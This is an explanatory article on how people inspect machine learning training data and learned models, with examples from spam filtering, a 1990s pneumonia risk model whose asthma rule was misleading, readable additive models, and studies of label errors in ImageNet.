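# Human oversight of machine learning training and inspection of learned models

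## What people can inspect in machine learning

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes out. A training procedure adjusts a mathematical object, the model, until its outputs on the examples are mostly right, and the builders hope that it will then do well on new cases. A spam filter, for example, can be trained on old emails that someone has sorted into junk and ordinary mail.

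Nobody writes the rules a model learns, so nobody can check them by reading source code. People can examine the training data, watch the training while it runs, and study the resulting model. Engineers, auditors and outside researchers do all three, with very uneven effort and success, and how far they get depends a lot on the quantity of data.

### From raw data to a trained model

To build the spam filter, someone first gathers emails, removes corrupted or duplicate messages, decides what counts as spam, and gives each message a label, the correct answer for that example. This work is called curation. Inspecting the data at this stage is simple in principle, because a person can open the file and read it. They may find wrong labels, private emails that should not be there, or a batch of messages that all come from one office.

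Training comes next. The model contains adjustable numbers called weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for the journal *Nature*, compare to knobs that set what output the machine gives for each input. Before training the outputs are useless. The procedure measures how wrong they are with a formula called the loss, or objective function. Suppose the filter should output 1 for spam, and outputs 0.3 for a message with the label "spam". Under one simple loss, half the squared difference, the error is 0.5 × (0.3 − 1)² = 0.245. The procedure then computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight rose by a tiny amount. It moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

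new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A training program adjusts the model over many small batches of examples until the average loss stops falling. A person can follow the loss on a chart, save copies of the model along the way (checkpoints) and try them out. The chart is limited evidence, though, because it condenses thousands of answers into one number. A falling loss shows that the model is getting more answers right, but not how it arrives at them.

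The builders then run the finished model on a test set, examples they held back from training. A good score is evidence that the model has done more than memorise. But if the test emails came from the same office as the training emails, both sets share that office's peculiarities, and a model that relies on them will still score well. So people also examine the model itself, either by comparing its outputs on inputs they choose or by studying its weights.

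Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning*, sort research on human participation roughly into data processing, interventions in training, and the design of whole systems around a human participant. They cite surveys in which scientists spend about 80% of their time processing data. They describe the goal as an accurate model at minimum cost, and most of this research is not aimed at inspection. In one approach they outline, people label the examples that the model cannot recognise, and the model is then trained again. This is a sensible use of people's time, but it shows them only the cases the model gets wrong and never those it gets right for a bad reason.

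### Where the training signal comes from

In supervised learning, the model learns from labeled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam". In self-supervised learning, the data has no labels, so the training procedure hides part of the data and has the model predict it from the rest. The first stage of language model training works this way, and the hidden part is usually the next word. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

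"Supervised" describes the source of a model's training signal, and "deep" describes the kind of model, a neural network with many layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. A model can be both, only one, or neither, though people often mistakenly contrast the two terms, as if deep learning had replaced an older, hand-guided method. A deep network that learns to recognise horses from labelled photographs is both. In 2015 LeCun and colleagues called supervised learning the most common form of machine learning, "deep or not". A spam filter that adds up a few dozen word counts is supervised but not deep, a language model in its first stage of training is deep but not supervised, and K-means, an old method for sorting data points into clusters, is neither.

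Developers can also train a single model on several signals in turn. LeCun and colleagues recount that researchers revived interest in deep networks around 2006 by first training the layers on unlabelled data and then adjusting the whole network with labels. Developers now train language models first by self-supervised learning on a large body of text, then by supervised learning on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning.

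The source of the training signal affects what people can inspect. When data is labelled, a second person can dispute each label, for example by arguing that an animal labelled as a horse is a mule. With unlabelled text, a reader can only judge whether the text belongs in the collection and what a model might learn from it. Reinforcement learning is harder still to inspect, because the model writes much of its training material during the run. People can examine the tasks and the grader beforehand, but they can read the model's attempts only during the run or after it.

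### Designed features and learned features

A feature is a measurable property of the input that a model uses. Before deep learning became dominant, people mostly designed features by hand. For example, *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999) represents each of 4,601 messages from Hewlett-Packard Labs, 1,813 of them spam, as 57 numbers. Forty-eight give the frequency of particular words, six give the frequency of particular characters, and three measure unbroken runs of capital letters.

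The simplest model for such data is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and calls the message spam if the sum passes a threshold. A person can print all 57 weights on one sheet of paper and look for odd ones. Hopkins and colleagues report, for example, that the word "george" and the number "650" both indicate that a message is not spam. The ordinary mail came from filed work and personal correspondence, and one of the dataset's four creators, George Forman, had an office telephone number with the area code 650. These features are excellent for filtering Forman's own mail but useless or worse for anyone else's, since a spammer could exploit them by writing "Dear George". For a general-purpose filter, the creators suggested either hiding those indicators from the model or collecting ordinary mail from a much wider range of people.

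Fifty-seven numbers leave out nearly everything about an email, including the order of the words. The documentation gives an error rate of about 7%, and when the creators required that no good message be lost, 20 to 25% of the spam got through. The usual argument for learned features is that hand-designed ones have limits like these, and that designing good ones takes engineering skill and knowledge of the subject. Hand design works badly for images. LeCun and colleagues use the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose. A deep network takes in the raw pixels and forms its own features, without an engineer specifying them. The first layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects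 and then to whole objects.

A deep network trained on the raw text of the Hewlett-Packard emails may well filter spam better than a model that uses designed features. It could also learn to rely on "george", since the word still predicts the label, but there would be no table with a row for that word. What the network learned about the word would be spread over many weights, and LeCun and colleagues put a typical deep network of 2015 at hundreds of millions of them. An engineer can add "george" to a hundred spam messages and check whether their spam scores fall. This is a good test, but she has to suspect "george" first, whereas with the designed features she only had to read the list.

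### Human choices in unlabelled data

Lao (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that people are still involved when models learn from images without labels or hand-designed features. The field calls this kind of learning "unsupervised", a term that usually includes self-supervised learning. People still choose the images. A photographer centres the animal in the frame, and the maker of the dataset decides that the picture is worth including. Lao ran ordinary image searches for "tiger" and "cup" and got tigers in standard poses and cups that often had their handles on the right.

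People also choose what the model should ignore. Many label-free methods show the model two altered versions of a picture, one perhaps mirrored, and train it to treat them as the same. This is harmless for photographs of cats, but a mirrored road sign can mean the opposite of the original. Lao supports the point with published results for DINO, a family of self-supervised image models. Performance on a standard recognition test rose with more training images as long as each picture centred on one object, and fell when the extra images were more generic, so the method depended on how people take photographs.

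Lao also counted papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Their share peaked at nearly 4% in 2021 and was close to 1% by 2025. Lao had a language model scan the full text of all 17,435 CVPR papers from 2015 to 2025. The resulting share rose from 10.13% in 2015 to 22.17% in 2021 and fell to 12.85% in 2025. The description of the method is ambiguous, but this appears to be the share of papers on unsupervised or self-supervised learning. For the 287 papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title, people checked by hand whether the method relied on a model already trained elsewhere. That reliance grew steadily, and a few model families accounted for much of it. A team that inspects its own data carefully can therefore still inherit choices that another team made years before.

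The hand check also measured how accurately the language model read the papers. The model's verdicts on reliance had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 81.8% against the human ones, so it missed nearly one in five of the papers that people had marked as dependent. People who use large datasets have to work this way, with a machine reading everything and people reading enough to find out how far to trust it. The 287 papers were not a random sample of the 17,435, so the error rates may be different for the rest.

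The counts show a change in what researchers do and how they describe it, but the argument that human choices amount to "supervision" rests instead on the examples of cups, road signs and DINO. Lao considers the objection that this point is trivial because every learning system involves human choices, and replies that unavoidable choices are all the more worth writing down. Lao proposes a short checklist for authors that covers data sources, filtering rules and any earlier training. This seems right, but making a choice involves much less than inspecting something. For example, someone who decides to collect every image from a list of websites has greatly shaped the data but may not have looked at any of the images.

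### How long it would take to read everything

How much people can inspect depends first on time. The examples here are three datasets of realistic sizes: 14,199 patient records, 14.2 million photographs (roughly the size of ImageNet, a well-known labelled collection), and 15 trillion tokens of text, on the scale of a large web corpus. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, counted here as three quarters of an English word. The examples assume that one person works 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year.

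| Material | Assumed pace | Hours | Working time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,199 patient records | 1 minute each | 237 | about 6 weeks |
| 14.2 million photographs | 2 seconds each | 7,889 | about 4 years |
| 15 trillion tokens | 250 words a minute | 750 million | about 375,000 years |

The reading speed is the best supported of these assumptions. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 238 words a minute, the last figure becomes about 394,000 years. The paces for records and photographs are generous guesses. Two seconds is enough to confirm that a photograph shows a horse, but probably too short to notice a small mark in the corner.

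No plausible correction to these estimates would change the comparison much. A thousand people could look at all the photographs in one working day. The same thousand would need 375 years to read the text, or more than 37 years if they skimmed at ten times the normal speed.

### What a sample can show

A person can learn about a corpus by reading a random sample of it. If a share *p* of the documents has some fault, the chance that none of *n* randomly drawn documents has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if none of the *n* documents has the fault, the reader can say with 95% confidence that it affects less than about 3/*n* of the corpus.

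In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented this rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without complications, and recommended it for any *n* above 30. They credit it to a 1983 paper by Hanley, a Canadian statistician. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate much above 3%, but that limit is not very reassuring if the complication is a serious injury.

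People can find common faults in a corpus by reading a random sample of it. If one document in a hundred is garbled, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 will include about thirty. Reading 3,000 documents of 1,000 words each takes one person five weeks. For a given rate of faults, these results depend on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

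Even a small share of a large corpus is a lot of text. If someone reads 3,000 documents and finds no faults, the fault rate could still be 0.1%, which in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 15 billion tokens, assuming that faulty documents are of average length. A fault that affects one document in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in that sample, yet more than 100,000 documents in the corpus would have it, at 1,000 words a document. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require reading three million documents without finding a fault. That would take a hundred years of work, and 15 million tokens could still be faulty. Whether such a small share does any harm depends on the fault. A few million tokens of garbled text probably have little effect, but the same amount of something that a model readily picks up might matter.

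The rule also holds only if the reader recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she notices it only half the time, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Some faults lie in how a collection was put together and cannot be found in any single document. Every email that mentioned George, for example, was sound and correctly labelled. A computer can search all 15 trillion tokens for a phrase, or count how often a word occurs alongside a label, but somebody has to think of the search or count first. Random reading can reveal faults that nobody has thought of, provided they are common.

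## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Home treatment costs far less than hospital care and can also be safer for mildly ill patients.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the main dataset, which covers 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Trained staff had read each patient's chart and coded more than 250 findings. Clinical experts then chose the 46 they knew or suspected had a bearing on survival, such as age, asthma, heart rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. So people had read every record before training began, and the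 inputs were designed features, like the word counts in the spam data.

About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they counted the deaths among the 10% of test patients with the lowest predicted risk, then the lowest 20%, and so on up to 60%. Among the 30% with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% had died for every model, and at every level the eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that it would take at least 27,000 patients, and usually more than 100,000, to show a real difference between logistic regression, the standard method in medicine, and any of the other models.

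One of the eight was a program that learns if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. A second program then picked a set of rules, counting a death among the "low risk" patients as much worse than a needless admission. When it counted such a death 30 times as heavily as a needless admission, the rules put 1,521 of the test patients (35%) in the low-risk group. Of these, 15 died, or about 1%, which was the rate the project's clinicians had asked for.

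### The asthma rule

Two decades later, Rich Caruana, a member of the original team, described one of its results in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and colleagues. From one of the project's datasets, the rule learner had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, the opposite of what any doctor would expect.

The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. None of the 46 features recorded treatment, so the models linked the lower death rate to asthma instead of intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have kept asthmatics from the treatment that had been saving them.

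The test scores could not reveal the problem because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A model that predicted a higher risk for patients with asthma would have scored slightly worse.

Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the rule, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care, so the explanation depends on their account. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because they found it again in 2015 with a new model trained on the same 14,199 patients. Both early papers state the general weakness behind it. The data covered only people in hospital, so anyone using the models to send patients home had to assume that patients who did well in hospital would also do well at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have solved this, but Cooper and colleagues rejected it as unethical. The team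 therefore knew from how the data were produced that some error of this kind was possible, and they found one by reading the rule.

The most accurate model was a neural network. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Caruana and colleagues report that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the large dataset and scored 0.86 to its 0.77 on another. The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to repair that, such as removing the asthma feature. But they worried about what else it might have learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern,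 but someone could correct it by changing a single weight.

They may have given up less accuracy than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Those figures match the ones in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), for 2,287 patients and a broader outcome that included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression scored 0.774 after training on 1,601 patients but 0.828 after training on 1,200, and the researchers suspected that their way of selecting variables had lowered the score in the larger run. The rule learner scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant.

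### Reading and correcting a curve

For their 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues used a type of model meant to be both accurate and readable, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y], its expected value, is the probability of death, p. The function g converts this probability into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the model can add separate contributions. The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature adds or subtracts at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each fⱼₖ is a heat map for two features together, such as age and cancer. The training procedure fits the single curves first and then searches the remaining errors for pairs worth adding. It kept 10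 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so with the 46 curves the model has 56 terms.

Suppose a doctor looks up an 86-year-old with asthma whose other terms all come to zero. The baseline is −2.20, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The age curve stands at about +0.35 for an 86-year-old. The asthma term is negative, and −0.40 will serve as an illustrative value. The doctor can leave that term alone, delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk:

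| Asthma term | Total log odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned (−0.40) | −2.25 | 9.5% |
| Deleted (0) | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| Redrawn (+0.40) | −1.45 | 19.0% |

The learned model gives a very old patient with asthma a slightly lower risk than the average pneumonia patient. Correcting the asthma term takes a minute and leaves the other 55 terms unchanged, but the +0.40 used in the correction is a doctor's judgement. These records can't be used to work out how asthmatics fare without intensive care, because most of them received it. For the same reason, the correction would appear as an error in a test on the same data.

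Deleting the curve also doesn't remove asthma from the model altogether. Asthma still counts towards another feature, the patient's number of chronic diseases, and wheezing has its own curve. Dropping the asthma column and retraining wouldn't fully remove its effect either, because the curves for correlated features would shift to make up for the missing one.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. They note that the original project had missed both problems. The original team also had readable models, so it seems that people can overlook a bad term even in a model they can read.

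The heart rate curve was high at both ends and flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The data contained no patients in that range because whoever coded the charts had entered both normal and missing values as zero, which covered 91% of patients. Cooper and colleagues had explained this coding in a note to their list of variables in 1997, so a careful reader could have learned of it without a model.

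The age curve is harder to interpret. Risk is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties, and jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the jump at 67 reflects retirement and changes in health insurance, and whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they say the second jump may also be an accident of the fitting. The curve shows exactly how the model uses age, but it is much weaker evidence about why old people die of pneumonia.

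### Whether readability costs accuracy

Caruana (2017) later generalized the lesson in a talk, saying that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a broader argument that covers courts and lenders as well as hospitals.

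Rudin mainly criticizes the practice of keeping an unreadable model, a "black box", and fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even an explanation that almost always agrees with the original may use different features. For example, an explanation based on race could match a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both. She argues that it is better to build a model that people can read in the first place.

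Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that comes in tables with meaningful columns. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it did about as well as three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences. In her own work on power failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and her team gained more by reading the results and fixing the data errors they revealed.

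The figures from Caruana and colleagues support her. People can read the first three models in this table but not the last two, which combine many small models. The second task was to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
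| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but if the old neural network kept a 0.02 advantage over logistic regression, it would score about 0.86, about the same as the additive model with pairwise terms.

Rudin also offers a conjecture about why this might be common. A finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. The conjecture doesn't provide a method for finding a simple model, and she concedes that the search can be computationally very hard and needs expert knowledge that many organisations lack.

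Small differences in accuracy can still matter. Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, argued in 2005 for seeking the most accurate model possible. The United States had about 4.1 million cases of pneumonia a year, and treating a patient in hospital cost 18 to 28 times as much as treating one at home, so even a slightly better model could save a lot of money and prevent a lot of harm. Rudin's proposed law would not settle this disagreement, because it would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but this is one researcher's experience, and most of her examples involve tabular data.

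The asthma rule is a good reason to side with her on tabular medical data. That rule improved test accuracy, so when a black box scores slightly higher than a readable model, part of its lead may come from patterns that doctors would remove if they saw them. Nobody can tell how large that part is without reading the black box.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

All this depends on people noticing errors in a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether they do. The 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

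The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four received identical predictions and differed only in whether the model was presented as using two features or eight, and whether participants saw its weights. Each person practiced on ten apartments with the true prices shown, then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

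People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. On the odd apartments, people who saw a model's weights were less likely to correct its big mistakes than people who saw only its output. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

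The disadvantage of seeing the model's weights probably came from having too much information. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage almost disappeared.

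The participants in these experiments were members of the public who priced flats one at a time. The pneumonia researchers had medical training and studied the whole model before anyone used it, so they were much better placed to notice that it wrongly treated asthma as lowering risk. The experiments therefore don't undermine that kind of inspection, but they are evidence against relying on a busy doctor to catch errors at the bedside because the curves are on the screen. Warning the doctor that a patient is unusual might help more than showing the curves.

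### Too many terms to read

A doctor who spent five minutes on each term could read the whole pneumonia model in under five hours. Caruana and colleagues also built a readmission model from data on 195,901 patients. It had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, and reading it at the same pace would take more than nine working weeks. Instead, they examined three patients and looked at the six terms that raised each patient's risk most.

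This is a sensible way to explain a prediction, but it is poorly suited to finding another rule like the asthma one, because the asthma term lowers risk and would appear at the far end of the list. Ranking all the terms by their effect on overall accuracy has a similar weakness, because a term that concerns few patients will rank low however large its errors for them. Caruana and colleagues suggest also considering each term's largest effect on any single patient, which should help.

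A model with thousands of features also spreads one fact over several terms. One of the three patients had been admitted 40 times in all, including 19 times in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. Each count has its own curve, and together they add 1.11 to the log odds, which triples the odds of readmission. Someone who decides that the model gives too much weight to past admissions has to find and edit all four curves.

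Even a small neural network is hard to interpret. The 1997 network had only about 600 weights, which would fit on a few pages. But each of its eight internal units mixed all the inputs, so only weights in the first layer were specific to asthma, and their effect depended on everything else about the patient. By 2005 the team was averaging ten networks with 15,104 weights each. The additive model stays readable because each of its terms uses at most two features, while a network can combine all 46 at once. Forty-six features make 1,035 pairs but 15,180 triples.

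Reading a model term by term also requires inputs that mean something on their own, as age and asthma do. Nobody would learn anything from the curve for the brightness of one pixel in a photograph.

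## ImageNet and its hand-checked labels

People can inspect photographs before training, because anyone can see whether one shows a horse. ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her group began building at Princeton University in 2007. They had people look at every image they kept. It became the standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers, and researchers have since rechecked its labels several times.

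### Building the database

The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into sets and links the sets in a hierarchy, where a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. WordNet has about 80,000 sets of nouns. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of these sets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each.

To find candidate images, the team typed each category's synonyms into several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team also searched for longer phrases ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of over 10,000 candidates per category. Only about 10% of image search results matched the category, so people had to remove the rest.

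The team hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check the candidate images. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries went through more than 160 million candidates between July 2008 and April 2010. Each worker saw a grid of images with the definition of one category and picked out every image that contained an object in that category, regardless of what else was in the picture. Workers never chose a name for an image, because each already had one from the search query that found it.

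Several workers judged each image, and the number of votes it needed depended on the category. The team first had at least ten workers vote on a random sample of each category's images. From those votes they calculated how likely an image was to be a good one after any combination of yes and no answers. Deng and colleagues give these probabilities for two categories:

| Votes | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
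|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Workers then kept voting on each remaining image until its probability reached a preset threshold. If the threshold was 0.95, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but even three would not be enough to accept one as a Burmese cat. This efficiently concentrates spending on the images people disagree about. However, the team seems to have known nothing about the sample images except how workers voted on them. If so, the table shows how well a few votes predict many votes, and a mistake that most people make about Burmese cats would go undetected.

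By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. That year, a separate group of people checked the images in 80 randomly chosen categories and judged 99.7% of them correct on average. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the database had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

Russakovsky and colleagues describe an annual competition that used part of the database. From 2012 it had 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for trying out models, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. The organisers themselves checked 1,500 of the test images and found five errors, so again 99.7% were correct. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that people who say a model was "trained on ImageNet" usually mean this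 smaller set.

### AlexNet and the end of designed image features

Entrants could give five guesses for each image, and the organisers counted an error only if none of the guesses matched the label. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network, now known as AlexNet, and got a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up's error was 26.2%.

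The runner-up used hand-designed features such as SIFT, a procedure that describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. Deng and colleagues had used SIFT in their own experiments in 2009. AlexNet instead learned its features from the pixels of the labelled photographs. Within two years almost every team in the competition used deep networks.

People still supplied the labels but no longer supplied the features. Someone inspecting the pneumonia data could question the 46 findings as well as the outcomes. With AlexNet, which had about 60 million weights, a person could easily check only the images and their labels.

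### Confirming a label instead of choosing one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) argue in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that people who only confirm a proposed label are poor at catching the search engine's mistakes, especially between similar categories. A worker who sees a small terrier under the heading "Norwich terrier" and doesn't know that the dataset has 23 other terrier breeds will probably confirm the label.

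They tested this on 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. They combined each image's original label with the top predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. New workers judged these labels one at a time, much as the original workers had. For nearly 40% of the images, the new workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's.

A second group of workers saw the most popular labels for each image side by side, picked one label for each object, and chose the main object. They found objects from more than one category in 2,156 of the images. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. Photographs in the category "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent than his helmet. Models still tended to predict "pickelhaube", so they had probably learned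 which of the two objects the ImageNet label refers to.

### Finding wrong labels with a model

Rechecking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers also use models to decide which labels a person should look at. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe one such method. It starts from a model's predicted probabilities for each image, which must come from a model that did not train on that image. For each category *j*, it then computes a threshold, the average probability of *j* among the images that carry the label *j*:

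tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) × Σ p(j; x), summed over the nⱼ images x with label j

An image counts as a likely *j* if its probability of *j* is at least tⱼ. If it passes the threshold for several categories, it counts towards the one with the highest probability. Here is an invented example with eight photographs:

| Photograph | Label | Probability of horse | Probability of mule | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
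| A | horse | 0.95 | 0.05 | horse |
| B | horse | 0.90 | 0.10 | horse |
| C | horse | 0.85 | 0.15 | horse |
| D | horse | 0.20 | 0.80 | mule |
| E | mule | 0.15 | 0.85 | mule |
| F | mule | 0.20 | 0.80 | mule |
| G | mule | 0.25 | 0.75 | mule |
| H | mule | 0.60 | 0.40 | neither |

The threshold for horse is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.725, and the threshold for mule is 0.70. Photograph D is labeled "horse" but passes the threshold for mule, so it is a suspected error. The model's best guess for photograph H also differs from its label, but 0.60 is below the threshold for horse. Each category has its own threshold because a model may be overconfident about some categories and underconfident about others.

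The method then scales the counts to match the number of photographs with each label. Of the four photographs labelled "horse", three count as horses and one as a mule. The three counted photographs labelled "mule" all count as mules, and this count scales up to four. The estimated error rate is therefore one in eight, or 12.5%. The method then ranks the photographs by the probability of the given label minus the highest other probability. D scores −0.60 and H scores −0.20, so D is the one photograph to send to a reviewer.

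This calculation assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on what the object really is. That is doubtful for photographs, since people are more likely to mislabel a distant mule than a close one. The method also can't find errors that the model has learned to repeat. If most of the mules in the training data were labeled "horse", the model would label them horses too.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten datasets. The method flagged 5,440 labels in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged image and confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the validation set.

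That was a large underestimate by the study's own definition of an error. Experts reviewed 1,934 images, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the workers' 5. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the method had left 89% of the images unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate to nearly 20%.

For more than half of the errors in the unflagged images, the original label and the model's alternative both fitted the picture. If only images whose original label the experts rejected count as errors, the same figures give an error rate of roughly 9%.

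Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 images where the workers preferred the alternative label, the large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models had learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes. The comparison favours ResNet-18, though, because a closely related network, ResNet-50, was used to select the images and generate the proposed corrections.

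### Relabelling the validation set

For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had people relabel the validation set by accepting or rejecting labels that several models proposed. Recent models improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones. The old labels were also no longer the best predictors of the new ones, so they may soon stop being useful for ranking models.

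The most thorough relabelling so far is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, who studied the images in a category and wrote a working definition before labelling anything. This was necessary because the official names are often misleading. The category "tiger cat", for example, contains tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The annotators worked on groups of similar categories and drew a box around each object that stood out, while a screen showed suggestions from models.

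The annotators found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3% of the images should have had more than one label, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" actually showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which no one could do for each of millions of images.

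The new labels also provide better evidence that models learn labelling habits. On single-label images where the old label was right, EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 97% and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 81%. Where the old label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 36% and GPT-5.4 46%.

Models can help relabel the images, but they cannot yet safely replace people. On difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a model now labels better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either alone. They acknowledge that the model's suggestions may sway the annotators, which would be a milder form of the problem with the original votes.

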